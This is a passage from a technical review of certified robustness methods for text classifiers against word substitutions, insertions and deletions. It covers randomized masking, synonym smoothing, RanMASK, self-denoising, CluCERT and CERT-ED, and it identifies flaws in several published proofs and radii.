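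Bouri and colleagues add a limit on curvature in their 2026 paper. Their smooth growth bound tensor $\mathcal{T}$ limits the second derivatives, and their guarantee allows a change of

$$\sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac12 \sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

They describe the result as tighter certified robustness, but for a given network this bound can never be tighter than the one from the growth bound matrix alone, because it adds a non-negative term to a sum that is already a valid limit. Curvature would help if the first term used the actual derivatives at the original text. For example, for $F(x) = x^2$ on $[0, 1]$, the growth bound $\mathcal{M}$ and the curvature bound $\mathcal{T}$ both equal 2. Moving from 0 to 0.5 changes $F$ by 0.25. The matrix alone gives a bound of 1, and the combined formula gives 1.25. Using the actual derivative at 0 plus the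 curvature term gives exactly 0.25. Penalizing curvature may still make training more effective.

### "Certified" figures that come from attacks

Both papers report a "certified robust accuracy", but the figures are accuracies measured under attack. Bouri and Saoud give 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than interval bound propagation. In their results, this is the accuracy under particle swarm search, and the LSTM trained with interval bound propagation has 67.6% under the same attack. Bouri and colleagues used the same search to get their 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten categories. These figures are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas the certified accuracies of Jia and colleagues are lower bounds.

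The two papers also measure accuracy under attack on different sets of texts. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues counted only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, which is why their convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers can have 90.7% accuracy under attack but only 63.3% on unaltered texts. In 2025, Bouri and Saoud attacked randomly sampled test texts, and the 2026 paper repeats their results unchanged for comparison. If the 2025 figures include texts that were misclassified before the attack, multiplying the 2026 figures by accuracy on unaltered texts makes the two sets of figures roughly comparable.

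| Particle swarm search | Matrix only (2025) | Matrix and tensor, as reported (2026) | Matrix and tensor, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this basis, adding the tensor lowers accuracy under attack in all four cases, and the reported gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo! Answers becomes a loss of about ten points.

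## Certifying by voting over randomly altered copies

Interval and linear bounds require access to the network's internals and tend to loosen with every layer. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses the network only to label texts. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a text and predicts the class with the most votes. If the original text and an attacker's version produce mostly the same copies, their votes can't differ much, so a large enough lead on the original proves that the attacker's version gets the same prediction. The proof covers only the vote, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the voting procedure rather than the network alone.

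The method comes from image recognition, where *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for copies with Gaussian noise, a small random change to every pixel value. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, derived the guarantee for hidden pixels. Versions for text hide or replace whole words. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied Levine and Feizi's guarantee to words under the name RanMASK. *RobustMask* (2025) used random masking to protect models that rank documents.

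### Masking most of the words

Let $x$ be a text of $n$ words. Pick a set $T$ of $s$ positions at random, with every such set equally likely, keep the words there, and replace all the others with a marker for a missing word. Call the masked copy $x_T$. A base classifier $f$, trained on masked texts, labels the copy. The vote share of class $c$ is

$$p_c(x) = \Pr_T\,[f(x_T) = c],$$

and the smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest share.

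Now let $x'$ differ from $x$ at a set $A$ of $r$ positions, and mask both texts with the same $T$. If $T$ contains no position from $A$, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. There are $\binom{n}{s}$ ways to choose $T$, and $\binom{n-r}{s}$ of them avoid $A$, so the probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

$$\Delta_r = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

Split the vote share into copies without and with a changed position:

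$$p_c(x) = \Pr[f(x_T) = c,\; T \cap A = \varnothing] + \Pr[f(x_T) = c,\; T \cap A \neq \varnothing].$$

The first term is the same for $x'$, and the second lies between 0 and $\Delta_r$ for both texts. Therefore

$$|p_c(x) - p_c(x')| \le \Delta_r.$$

Fewer changes give a smaller $\Delta$, so this bound holds on the whole Hamming ball of radius $r$. The right class $y$ keeps its majority on every text in the ball if

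$$p_y(x) - \Delta_r > \tfrac12.$$

With more than two classes, it is enough that $p_y(x) - \Delta_r$ exceeds $p_c(x) + \Delta_r$ for every other class $c$. If the right class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%, the majority test works for a $\Delta_r$ of up to 0.10, while the comparison with the runner-up works for up to 0.225. Levine and Feizi still use the majority test in their experiments. Comparing with the runner-up requires bounds on the shares of all classes, which can make the estimates less precise when there are many classes.

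The derivation does not depend on which words the attacker substitutes, so the guarantee covers the plain Hamming ball, in which the attacker may use any word in the vocabulary. It also covers misspellings.

### A limit that no classifier can exceed

For a text of 50 words with five kept, the numbers are as follows.

| Budget $r$ | $\Delta_r$ | Vote share the right class needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
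| 2 | 0.192 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 0.853 |
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.923 |
| 6 | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| 7 | 0.546 | impossible |

With seven changes, more than half of the masked copies show a changed word. Even if every copy of the original votes for the right class, the bound allows for all the affected copies switching to the same wrong class. So no base classifier, however good, can get a certificate for more than six changed words here. Having more classes doesn't help, because the comparison with the runner-up still requires $\Delta_r < 1/2$ even when the top class gets every vote.

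The limit depends only on $n$ and $s$. For long texts, $\Delta_r$ is close to $1 - (1 - r/n)^s$, so the largest certifiable budget is roughly $n(1 - 2^{-1/s})$, or 13% of the words when $s = 5$. In the 50-word text, keeping ten words lowers the limit to three changes, and keeping one word raises it to 24. Since $\Delta_1 = s/n$, a method that keeps at least half the words can't certify a single change.

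Keeping very few words, however, gives the base classifier little information. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They report the median certified radius, which is the largest number of changes that the certificate covers for at least half of the test images, counting misclassified images as failures.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
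|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

When there are few pixels, adding more improves the votes faster than it raises $\Delta$. Beyond about 45 pixels, most votes are already right, so $\Delta$ rises faster than the votes improve.

### Counting votes

A 50-word text has 2.1 million possible copies with five words kept, and longer texts have far more, so one has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. The usual procedure draws one sample to identify the leading class and a second to estimate its share. Using the same sample for both would tend to overstate the share of whichever class happened to do well in it.

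The Clopper–Pearson method turns the second count into a lower bound on the true share, with a chosen probability $\alpha$ of error. If all $N$ votes go to one class, the bound is the share $p$ for which $p^N = \alpha$, so

$$\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/N}.$$

For 1,000 unanimous votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is 0.993, which is just enough to certify six changes in the 50-word text, since that requires 0.987. For 500 unanimous votes, the bound is 0.986, which is too low. With 1,000 votes, the certificate for six changes still holds if two votes dissent, but not if three do.

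Levine and Feizi use 1,000 copies for the first step and 10,000 for the second, and Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 and 5,000. At 1,000 texts per second, the 6,000 runs in Zeng and colleagues' setup take six seconds per text, or an hour and forty minutes for a test set of 1,000. Unlike the time for enumeration, this time does not depend on the budget or the number of candidate words. However, ordinary use also becomes slower, because every prediction needs a vote.

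The error probability applies to each text separately. Both papers set $\alpha = 0.05$, so in 1,000 texts we should expect up to 50 lower bounds that are too high, compared with up to one at $\alpha = 0.001$. A bound that is too high doesn't always produce a false certificate, since the text may still be robust, but 5% is a high error probability to allow in something presented as a proof.

The guarantee also concerns the exact vote shares, while a deployed classifier estimates them again for each input. Suppose the lower bound on the winning class's share is 0.993 for the original text and the attacker makes six changes. The certificate guarantees a share of only about 0.506 on the altered text, and in the worst case a new vote of 1,000 copies would pick a different class more than a third of the time. Levine and Feizi therefore let the classifier abstain when the sampled votes are too close,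 and count abstentions as successes for the attacker in their attack tests.

### Masking only the open positions

If the attacker can change words only in an index set $I$ of $m$ positions, there is no reason to hide the others. One keeps $s$ of the $m$ open words, masks the rest of $I$, and leaves everything outside $I$ visible. The proof goes through unchanged with $m$ in place of $n$:

$$\Delta_r = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-r}{s}}{\binom{m}{s}}.$$

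Suppose twelve of the 50 words are open and each copy keeps one of them. Then $\Delta_2 = 2/12 \approx 0.167$, slightly lower than the earlier 0.192, and the base classifier receives 39 words instead of five. The limit is five changes, because $\Delta$ reaches exactly 0.5 at six. Keeping three open words instead of one lowers the limit to two.

One can also set $s = 0$. All copies are then identical, $\Delta$ is zero at every budget, and the classifier is robust because it ignores the open positions. This is sensible if the open words contribute little to the label. For any $s$, the certificate does not cover an attacker who changes even one word outside $I$, since that word appears in every copy.

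### Drawing synonyms instead of masks

Ye and colleagues make their random copies by replacing words with similar ones. For each word $w$, they define a neighbourhood $P_w$ of words that may appear in its place, which is usually larger than the candidate set. To make a copy, they draw a word uniformly at random from the neighbourhood at each position, independently of the other positions.

Suppose the attacker replaces $w$ with $w'$, and the two neighbourhoods have the same size. The share of words they have in common is

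$$o(w, w') = \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}.$$

A copy of the original could also be a copy of the altered text if the word drawn at every changed position lies in the overlap between the two neighbourhoods. The probability of this is the product of the overlaps. Since both neighbourhoods have the same size, any such copy is equally likely under the two texts, so only the remaining copies can make the vote shares differ.

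For the worst attack, let $o_i$ be the smallest overlap between the word at position $i$ and any of its synonyms, and sort these values from low to high. An attacker with a budget of $r$ does most damage at the $r$ positions with the lowest overlaps, so the vote shares move by at most

$$\Delta_r = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{r} o_{(j)}.$$

The tests from the masking certificate then apply as before. Suppose eight words of a review have an overlap of 0.95 and all the others have an overlap of 1. With no budget, $\Delta = 1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.337$, so the right class needs 84% of the votes. With a budget of three, $\Delta$ is 0.143 and 64% is enough. (These overlaps are invented.)

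Words with an overlap of 1 do not weaken the certificate, however many of them change, which is how the method can certify a full substitution set. Ye and colleagues obtain such words by building neighbourhoods from connected words, meaning words linked by a chain of synonyms. If at most $K$ words are connected to $w$, its neighbourhood is the whole connected group. All members of the group then share one neighbourhood, so replacing one with another leaves the distribution of copies unchanged. In larger groups, the neighbourhood is the $K$ connected words nearest to $w$, and the overlap can fall below 1. Synonyms always belong to the same group, so the assumption of equal sizes holds.

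As $K$ grows, the method comes closer to treating every connected group as a single word, even if some words in the group have opposite meanings. The results for a convolutional network on IMDB show this drawback.

| $K$ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

At $K = 1{,}000$, nearly every correct prediction comes with a certificate, but a third of the predictions are wrong.

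The certified accuracies are for the full substitution set, where two words count as synonyms if their counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies per text and allowed a 1% chance of error. For two classes, their confidence bound requires the lead of the right class to exceed $2\Delta$ by about 0.046. They tested on 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews, the latter with five classes. They also ran the two interval-bound methods from 2019 on the same sets.

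| Method and network | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues), convolutional | 79.7% | 14.0% |
| Interval bounds (Huang and colleagues), convolutional | 78.7% | 12.4% |
| Random synonyms, convolutional | 81.2% | 24.9% |
| Random synonyms, character-level convolutional | 82.0% | – |
| Random synonyms, BERT | 87.4% | – |

On IMDB, the gain over interval bounds with the same type of network is only about 18 reviews. The BERT result in the last row was more important in 2020, because interval bounds could not handle BERT at all. Ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on these reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. On Amazon, the method certifies only a quarter of the reviews, but that is ten percentage points more than the better interval-bound method.

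*Text-CRS* (2023) uses a distribution in which a synonym's probability decreases in steps with its distance from the original word, on the grounds that giving all synonyms the same probability is unrealistic. But the guarantee holds as long as one can calculate how much the distributions of copies of the original and attacked texts overlap, even if the copies don't resemble real writing. A better distribution could still help by preserving more of the meaning, which would give the right class more votes.

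### What each method assumes about the attacker's words

The synonym certificate is valid only if the attacker's words come from the table used to compute the overlaps. Zeng and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic. Published attacks use tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, generate candidates with BERT while they run, or misspell words, and a defender doesn't know which of these to expect. Masking allows any replacement words and assumes only a limit on how many words change.

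This is a strong argument for masking when defending a spam filter. It matters less for measurement, where the candidate sets are part of the definition and everybody knows them. The two certificates also cover quite different sets. One allows every word to change, but only to a listed synonym, and the other allows up to six words out of 50 to change to any word.

Because any word can be substituted, the plain Hamming ball around a short text includes texts with a different correct label. Zeng and colleagues do not count these as adversarial examples, but $\Delta$ does not exclude them, so the vote has to be stable on them as well. A classifier therefore cannot be both certified and accurate around a text whose label depends on one word.

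### The tight certificate

When a copy can contain random words, the overlap argument may waste information, because some copies are possible under both texts but more likely under one. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) showed how to use this difference in likelihood in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. In their scheme, each position keeps its original value with probability $a$ and otherwise takes one of $k$ other values, each with probability $b = (1-a)/k$. They described the scheme for pixels but noted that it also works for token sequences of fixed length.

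Suppose the right class has a vote share of $p$ on the original text. Of all base classifiers that would produce this share, which has the lowest share on the altered text? To find it, sort the possible copies by the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{copy} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{copy} \mid x')}$$

from high to low. The worst classifier votes for the right class on the copies at the top of this order, until their total probability under $x$ reaches $p$. These are the votes that are worth least under $x'$. Adding up the probabilities of the same copies under $x'$ gives the lowest possible share, and the text has a certificate if it exceeds one half.

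For example, suppose only one word is changed, that word has only one alternative, and $a = 0.8$. The other positions have the same distribution under both texts, so they cancel in the ratio.

| Word in the copy | Probability from $x$ | Probability from $x'$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Replacement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

If $p = 0.9$, the worst classifier uses all of the first row and half of the second. Its share on the altered text is $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, so the certificate succeeds. The simpler argument relies only on the fact that the two distributions differ by 0.6, which gives a lower bound of $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ and no certificate.

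In this example, the right class needs a share above 0.875 for one change, 0.969 for two, 0.992 for three and 0.993 for four. The threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it, because every copy is possible under both texts. So, unlike masking, this method has no absolute limit on the number of changes it can certify, though the number of votes sets a practical one. At $\alpha = 0.001$, one thousand unanimous votes are just enough to certify four changes, and five would take about 2,300.

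The advantage over masking shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. For one change and $a \le 1/2$, the threshold is $0.5 + a - b$, compared with $0.5 + a$ for masking that keeps the same share of words. With eight alternatives and $a = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.71 instead of 0.80. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, $b$ is close to zero and nearly all the advantage disappears.

Random replacement also makes the base classifier's job harder, since it can't tell which words are original. Levine and Feizi calculate that a masked image can carry more than twice as much information as a randomly altered one at the same threshold for one change. Their median certified radius on MNIST was 8 pixels, against 4 for the scheme of Lee and colleagues, and 16 against 1 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. (The ImageNet comparison is uneven, because Lee and colleagues count each colour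 channel as a separate pixel.)

The tightness of a bound shouldn't be confused with the robustness of the network. Lee and colleagues compared two certificates for the same smoothed network on black-and-white digits. Theirs gave an average radius of 3.46 pixels, and the one for Gaussian noise gave 1.80. They also tested every change of one or two pixels. The network withstood all one-pixel changes on 95.4% of the images and all two-pixel changes on 92.6%, while their certificate had guaranteed this for 92.1% and 77.4%. A tight bound is the best that one can derive from the vote share alone, but it must hold for the worst classifier with that share, and the actual network is usually more robust.

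For masking, sorting the copies gives $\Delta_r$ again. Copies that show a changed word are possible under only one of the texts, so they come first in the order, and the rest have a ratio of 1. Ye and colleagues prove that their bound is tight in the same sense. Improving either bound requires knowing more about the base classifier than its vote shares.

### RanMASK's correction factor

Zeng and colleagues try to use such knowledge. Changing a word can only take votes away from the right class on copies that had voted for it in the first place. For a set $A$ of changed positions, let

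$$\beta_A = \Pr[f(x_T) = c \mid T \cap A \neq \varnothing].$$

The second term in the split vote share above is exactly $\beta_A \Delta_r$, and at worst the attacker reduces it to zero. Therefore

$$p_c(x') \ge p_c(x) - \beta_A \Delta_r,$$

which is tighter than the earlier bound whenever $\beta_A$ is less than 1.

This is correct for a known set $A$. But the attacker chooses which words to change, so a certificate for the whole ball needs the *largest* $\beta_A$ over all sets of $r$ positions. Zeng and colleagues propose estimating $\beta$ as an average over randomly chosen sets. They find that this average is almost identical to the vote share $p_c(x)$ and use the vote share instead.

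The average of $\beta_A$ matches $p_c(x)$ because the two are mathematically identical for any classifier and any $r$. Every copy keeps $s$ positions, so a random set $A$ of size $r$ has the same probability $\Delta_r$ of overlapping each copy's kept positions, and all copies have equal weight in the average. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether the substitution is safe.

A small example shows that it isn't. In it, a ten-word review has four favourable words, and each altered copy keeps two of the ten words. The base classifier votes "positive" if a copy contains at least one favourable word.

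1. There are 45 possible copies, and 30 of them contain a favourable word, so the positive share is 0.667.
2. For one change, $\Delta_1 = 2/10 = 0.2$. RanMASK's rule gives $0.667 - 0.667 \times 0.2 = 0.533$, which is above one half, so it issues a certificate.
3. The attacker replaces one of the favourable words with a word that makes the base classifier vote "negative" whenever it appears. Nine copies contain that position, and all nine had voted "positive".
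4. Only 21 positive votes remain out of 45, or 0.467, and the prediction changes.

Here $\beta$ is 1 for each favourable word and 4/9 for each of the other six, so its average is 0.667. Levine and Feizi's original rule gives $0.667 - 0.2 = 0.467$ and correctly withholds the certificate. There is no sampling error, since all the shares are exact.

The guarantee therefore does not hold under the approximation. It is most likely to fail for the words an attacker would pick, because copies that show an influential word tend to vote for the right class, which makes $\beta$ high for that word. For a budget of one, estimating $\beta$ separately for each position and using an upper confidence bound on the largest value would restore the guarantee. For larger budgets, the number of sets of positions grows quickly, so setting $\beta = 1$ is simpler. In the 50-word example, this raises the vote share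 needed to certify five changes only from 0.867 to 0.923, and the limit remains six changes.

### RanMASK's published radii

Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, and certified 1,000 test texts each from AG News and SST-2, a two-class version of the film-review sentences. The table's last column gives the largest budget that a unanimous vote could certify for a text of typical length, taken here as 43 words for AG News and 19 for SST-2.

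| Dataset | Words masked | Accuracy | Published median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| AG News | 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| AG News | 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |

Several published medians are higher than is possible, and $\beta$ can't explain this, because RanMASK's own rule also requires $\Delta_r < 1/2$. The likely cause is the printed procedure, which starts at zero changes, adds one after every successful test, and returns the number at which the test first fails. Each radius would then be one too high, and the best medians would be four words on AG News and one on SST-2, instead of the five and two in the abstract.

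The substitution for $\beta$ may lower them further. With 90% of a 43-word text masked, certifying four changed words requires a vote share of about 0.75 under RanMASK's rule and 0.83 under the valid one. If at least half of the texts reach 0.75, a median of at least two words still holds, because two words require only 0.68 under the valid rule. Confirming a median of three or four would require recalculating from the individual votes. The median of one word on SST-2 is uncertain for the same reason.

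Masking also reduces accuracy more on SST-2 than on AG News. With 90% of the words masked, accuracy on AG News is still 91.1%, since many words indicate the topic. On SST-2 it is 49.6%, no better than guessing, because the few words that express an opinion are usually hidden. *CERT-ED* (2024), which repeated the method on more datasets, reports a similar drop on IMDB, to 50% with 95% of the words masked.

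Zeng and colleagues also attacked their classifiers, and the results show how misleading accuracy under attack can be when a classifier votes. The next table gives this accuracy for TextFooler on AG News, with BERT as the base classifier. "Averaged scores" means the classifier averages the network's scores over the copies instead of counting votes.

| Classifier | Counting votes | Averaged scores |
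|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms (Ye and colleagues) | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| 90% of words masked | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| 5% of words masked | 68.6% | 13.2% |

Under voting, masking 5% of the words appears more robust than masking 90%, even though it can't certify robustness to a single word change. Zeng and colleagues explain that when few words are masked, nearly all copies vote the same way, so a small change to the text doesn't change the vote shares. TextFooler then gets stuck because it uses changes in the scores to choose its next word. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging the copies' scores instead of voting when comparing defences. An attack that uses only the predicted label would be another useful check, since it doesn't depend on small changes in the scores.

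One more variant uses a language model to choose what to mask, making less probable words more likely to be hidden. On SST-2, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. The certificate does not cover this variant. The derivation of $\Delta$ assumes that the original and altered texts are equally likely to receive any given mask, but here the attacker's words affect which positions stay visible.

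## Extending certificates to large language models and to insertions and deletions

A vote over altered copies of a text needs only the model's answers, so it also suits large language models that users can query but not inspect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* that they know of no other approach that could certify such models.

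Masking works less well when nobody can train the model for it. Unlike the RoBERTa classifiers of Zeng and colleagues, a general-purpose model hasn't been trained on masked texts for the task. This doesn't change Δ, the largest possible shift in the votes, but it lowers the correct label's share of the votes, so the certificate can cover fewer changes. In the earlier 50-word text with five words kept, a model that labels 80% of the copies correctly gets a certificate for three changes, while one that labels 60% correctly gets none.

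### Filling in the masks before classifying

Zhang and colleagues have the model repair each masked copy before it classifies the sentence, a step they call self-denoising. They prompt the model, with a few worked examples, to fill in the masked words so that the sentence is fluent and keeps its meaning. When they mask most of the words, too few remain for the model to guess the rest, so they delete the mask markers and have it classify the remaining words.

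The guarantee still holds because the filling step sees only the masked text. Let $D$ be the filling step, $f$ the classification and $x_T$ the copy that keeps the words at the positions in $T$. The vote share is now

$$p_c(x) = \Pr_T\,[f(D(x_T)) = c].$$

Suppose the attacker's text $x'$ differs from $x$ only at positions that $T$ hides. Then $x_T$ and $x'_T$ are the same masked text, so $D$ receives the same input. Even if the model samples its answers at random, each label has the same probability for both texts. Filling and classifying together form a base classifier for masked texts, so the derivation of Δ, which holds for any base classifier, still applies. The derivation would fail if the prompt also contained the full text, for instance to help the model reconstruct it.

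Zhang and colleagues tested Alpaca, an open language model from 2023, without further training. With up to 5% of the words changed, self-denoising raised certified accuracy by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News compared with plain masking. These are probably relative gains, since the same comparison lists a rise from 58.5% to 70.0% as 19.7%. A 5% budget allows only about one changed word in a typical SST-2 sentence.

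Accuracy on unaltered SST-2 sentences was 90.0% with self-denoising, 84.0% with plain masking and 89.0% without smoothing. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, it fell to 64.5%, 52.5% and 52.0%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues refer to RanMASK's printed procedure for the certified radii, so their figures may share its faults, the averaged factor β and radii that are one too high. The comparison with plain masking is less affected, because both methods would share these faults.

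They also suggest trying several mask rates for each text. This is risky because an altered text might get a different rate from the original, and the two sets of copies would no longer match. In their experiments, they avoided this problem by choosing the settings on separate validation texts.

### CluCERT

Self-denoising runs the model twice on each copy and does not check whether the filled-in words fit. Wang and colleagues try to solve both problems in CluCERT (December 2025).

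1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and only the top $L$ words stay. All later steps use this refined text.
2. The program masks random words and fills each gap with a synonym from WordNet, an embedding table or a specialist word list. This needs no language model.
3. It turns each copy into a vector, groups similar copies into clusters and keeps the largest cluster. It also discards copies whose similarity to the original input is too low.
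4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the majority wins.

The certificate for $r$ changes requires the winning class to lead every other class by more than $2\gamma\Delta_r$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is meant to measure how often the prediction changes when a copy shows a changed word. A smaller $\gamma$ gives larger radii.

Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model, with 2,000 examples from each dataset and 1,000 altered copies of each example. They shortened the texts the same way for the two older methods.

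| Method | Average radius, SST-2 | Average radius, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 |

CluCERT processes 1,000 copies an estimated 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising. A separate test used Vicuna, an open model, and TextBugger, an attack that misspells or replaces words. The attack succeeded on 29.8% of AG News items against CluCERT and 34.4% against self-denoising.

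### Where CluCERT's proof fails

Wang and colleagues start the proof like the one for masking. They conclude that the original and altered texts produce the same copy if the random mask hides every changed word. The masked copies do match, but the filled copies need not, because the program looks up synonyms of the hidden word to fill each gap. In their illustration, the gap left by a word B is filled with B′, a substitute for B.

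A ten-word review might contain the word "thoughtful", which the program fills with "considerate" whenever it is hidden. Each copy keeps four words, so $\Delta_1 = 0.4$. If the model votes "positive" whenever either word appears, all the copies vote "positive". Under the rule, one change can lower the positive share from 1 to 0.6 at worst, so the review gets a certificate. The attacker then replaces "thoughtful" with "polite", which the program fills with "courteous". If the model treats both as faint praise and votes "negative", the positive share falls to 0. The certificate fails because the program replaces the hidden word with a synonym, so the attacker's change affects even the copies that hide it.

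Synonym filling can still have a valid certificate if one combines masking with the overlaps of Ye and colleagues. Suppose the program draws each filling at random from a neighbourhood of the hidden word, all neighbourhoods of interchangeable words have the same size, and the attacker uses only listed synonyms. The two copies can then agree if the mask hides all $r$ changed words and every filling comes from the words that the two neighbourhoods share. The bound becomes

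$$\Delta'_r = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} \prod_{j=1}^{r} o_{(j)},$$

where $o_{(1)}, \dots, o_{(r)}$ are the $r$ smallest overlaps. With five of 50 words kept and an overlap of 0.95, $\Delta'_1$ is 0.145 instead of 0.1. If the neighbourhoods have no words in common, it is 1 and nothing can be certified.

Refinement causes a different problem, because changing one word in the submitted text can change two positions in the refined text. Suppose refinement shortens "the crew was thoughtful and patient despite the delay" to "crew thoughtful patient delay". If the attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "polite", the new word might rank too low to stay and "despite" might be kept instead, which gives "crew patient despite delay". Wang and colleagues compute the radius on the refined text, so at best it covers an attacker who makes changes after the ranking. A safe alternative would be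 to replace words from a fixed list with a marker. Whether a word stays would then depend on that word alone, and one substitution would still change one position.

Clustering can make a narrow majority look unanimous. Suppose 60% of the copies vote "positive", the rest vote "negative", and the clusters separate the two groups. Keeping the larger cluster raises the positive share to 1. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the rule now grants a certificate, although an attacker could lower the unfiltered share to 0.4. The negative cluster would then be larger, and the filtered share would drop from 1 to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering enlarges the radius when it strengthens the winning class's lead, but the proof assumes that $\Delta$ still limits how far the votes can move after filtering. Their confidence bounds have a similar weakness, because they treat the copies in the chosen cluster as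 independent draws.

The value used for $\gamma$ is also too low. By definition, $\gamma$ is the largest probability of a changed prediction over all pairs of texts within the budget and all masks that leave a changed word visible. If the filling and the model are deterministic, $\gamma$ is 1 if the prediction changes for even one pair and mask. Wang and colleagues instead set $\gamma$ to the vote share of the winning class, the approximation that fails for RanMASK's β.

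CluCERT's published radii therefore do not certify robustness for the texts that users submit. The classifier may still be fairly robust, and its results under attack are empirical evidence of that.

### A check for claimed certificates

The same faults could occur in any method that adds steps to randomized smoothing. Readers can find most of them without going through the whole proof.

1. Write down everything that happens between the submitted text and the final label, including prompts, shortening and filters. The certificate has to cover this whole procedure.
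2. Replace one word in a text and apply the same random mask to both versions, choosing one that hides the changed word. If the model receives different inputs, the masking bound does not apply.
3. Look for steps that read the unmasked text or compare copies with one another. If replacing a word can change what such a step does, the proof needs a bound that includes this effect.
4. Check that the radius counts changes to the submitted text, not to a shortened version.
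5. Check that any estimated factor covers the worst positions and not the average ones, and that the radius is the last one that passed the test, not the first that failed.
6. Take some short texts with certificates and try every single substitution. With twelve open positions and eight alternatives each, this means 96 votes per text. A changed prediction refutes the certificate, unless it falls within the stated probability of error.

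### When the attacker can add or remove words

All the guarantees so far assume that the two texts have equal length. An attacker can turn "the film was dull and far too long" into "the new film was dull and too long" by inserting "new" and deleting "far". This shifts the words in between by one place, so the texts differ at five of eight positions. A classifier that reads only the first 100 words is even more vulnerable, since one word inserted at the start can change all 100 positions. As *CERT-ED* points out, a single inserted word is enough to void a certificate for substitutions.

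Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For the two sentences about the film, this distance is 2. A substitution counts as one edit, so every text within Hamming distance $r$ is also within edit distance $r$. A certificate for $r$ edits therefore covers $r$ substitutions, but not the other way round.

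CERT-ED (2024) makes its copies by deleting each word independently with probability $p$ and closing the gaps. If the attacker has substituted $r$ words, apply the same random deletions to both texts. All $r$ changed words disappear with probability $p^r$, and the two copies are then identical. The vote shares can therefore differ by at most

$$1 - p^r.$$

For a deletion rate of 0.9, the values are as follows.

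| Substitutions $r$ | $1 - p^r$ | Vote share the right class needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.52 | impossible |

The limit is six changes for a text of any length. Masking 90% of a 50-word text has the same limit.

Insertions work similarly. If $x'$ is $x$ with $r$ extra words, a copy of $x'$ loses all of them with probability $p^r$, and what remains is distributed exactly like a copy of $x$. So

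$$p_c(x') \ge p^r\, p_c(x).$$

Masking can't achieve this, because a masked extra word still takes up a position and shifts the others.

Removing words from the text changes the votes much less. Every copy of the shorter text is also a possible copy of the longer one, so if *all* copies of the longer text vote "spam", all copies of the shorter one do too. With a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the formulas in *CERT-ED* guarantee the same prediction after any five substitutions, six insertions or 21 deletions. For a mixture of edits, the limit is five, the same as for substitutions. A deployed classifier counts the votes on the text it receives, and if the attacker has only inserted words, the original is that text with words removed. So an attacker who can only insert words is the easiest to certify against.

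The next table compares CERT-ED with RanMASK, using RoBERTa trained on the kind of copies each method uses. LUN and SatNews are collections of reliable and unreliable news. Each row uses the best of three rates for that dataset.

| Dataset | Words removed | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
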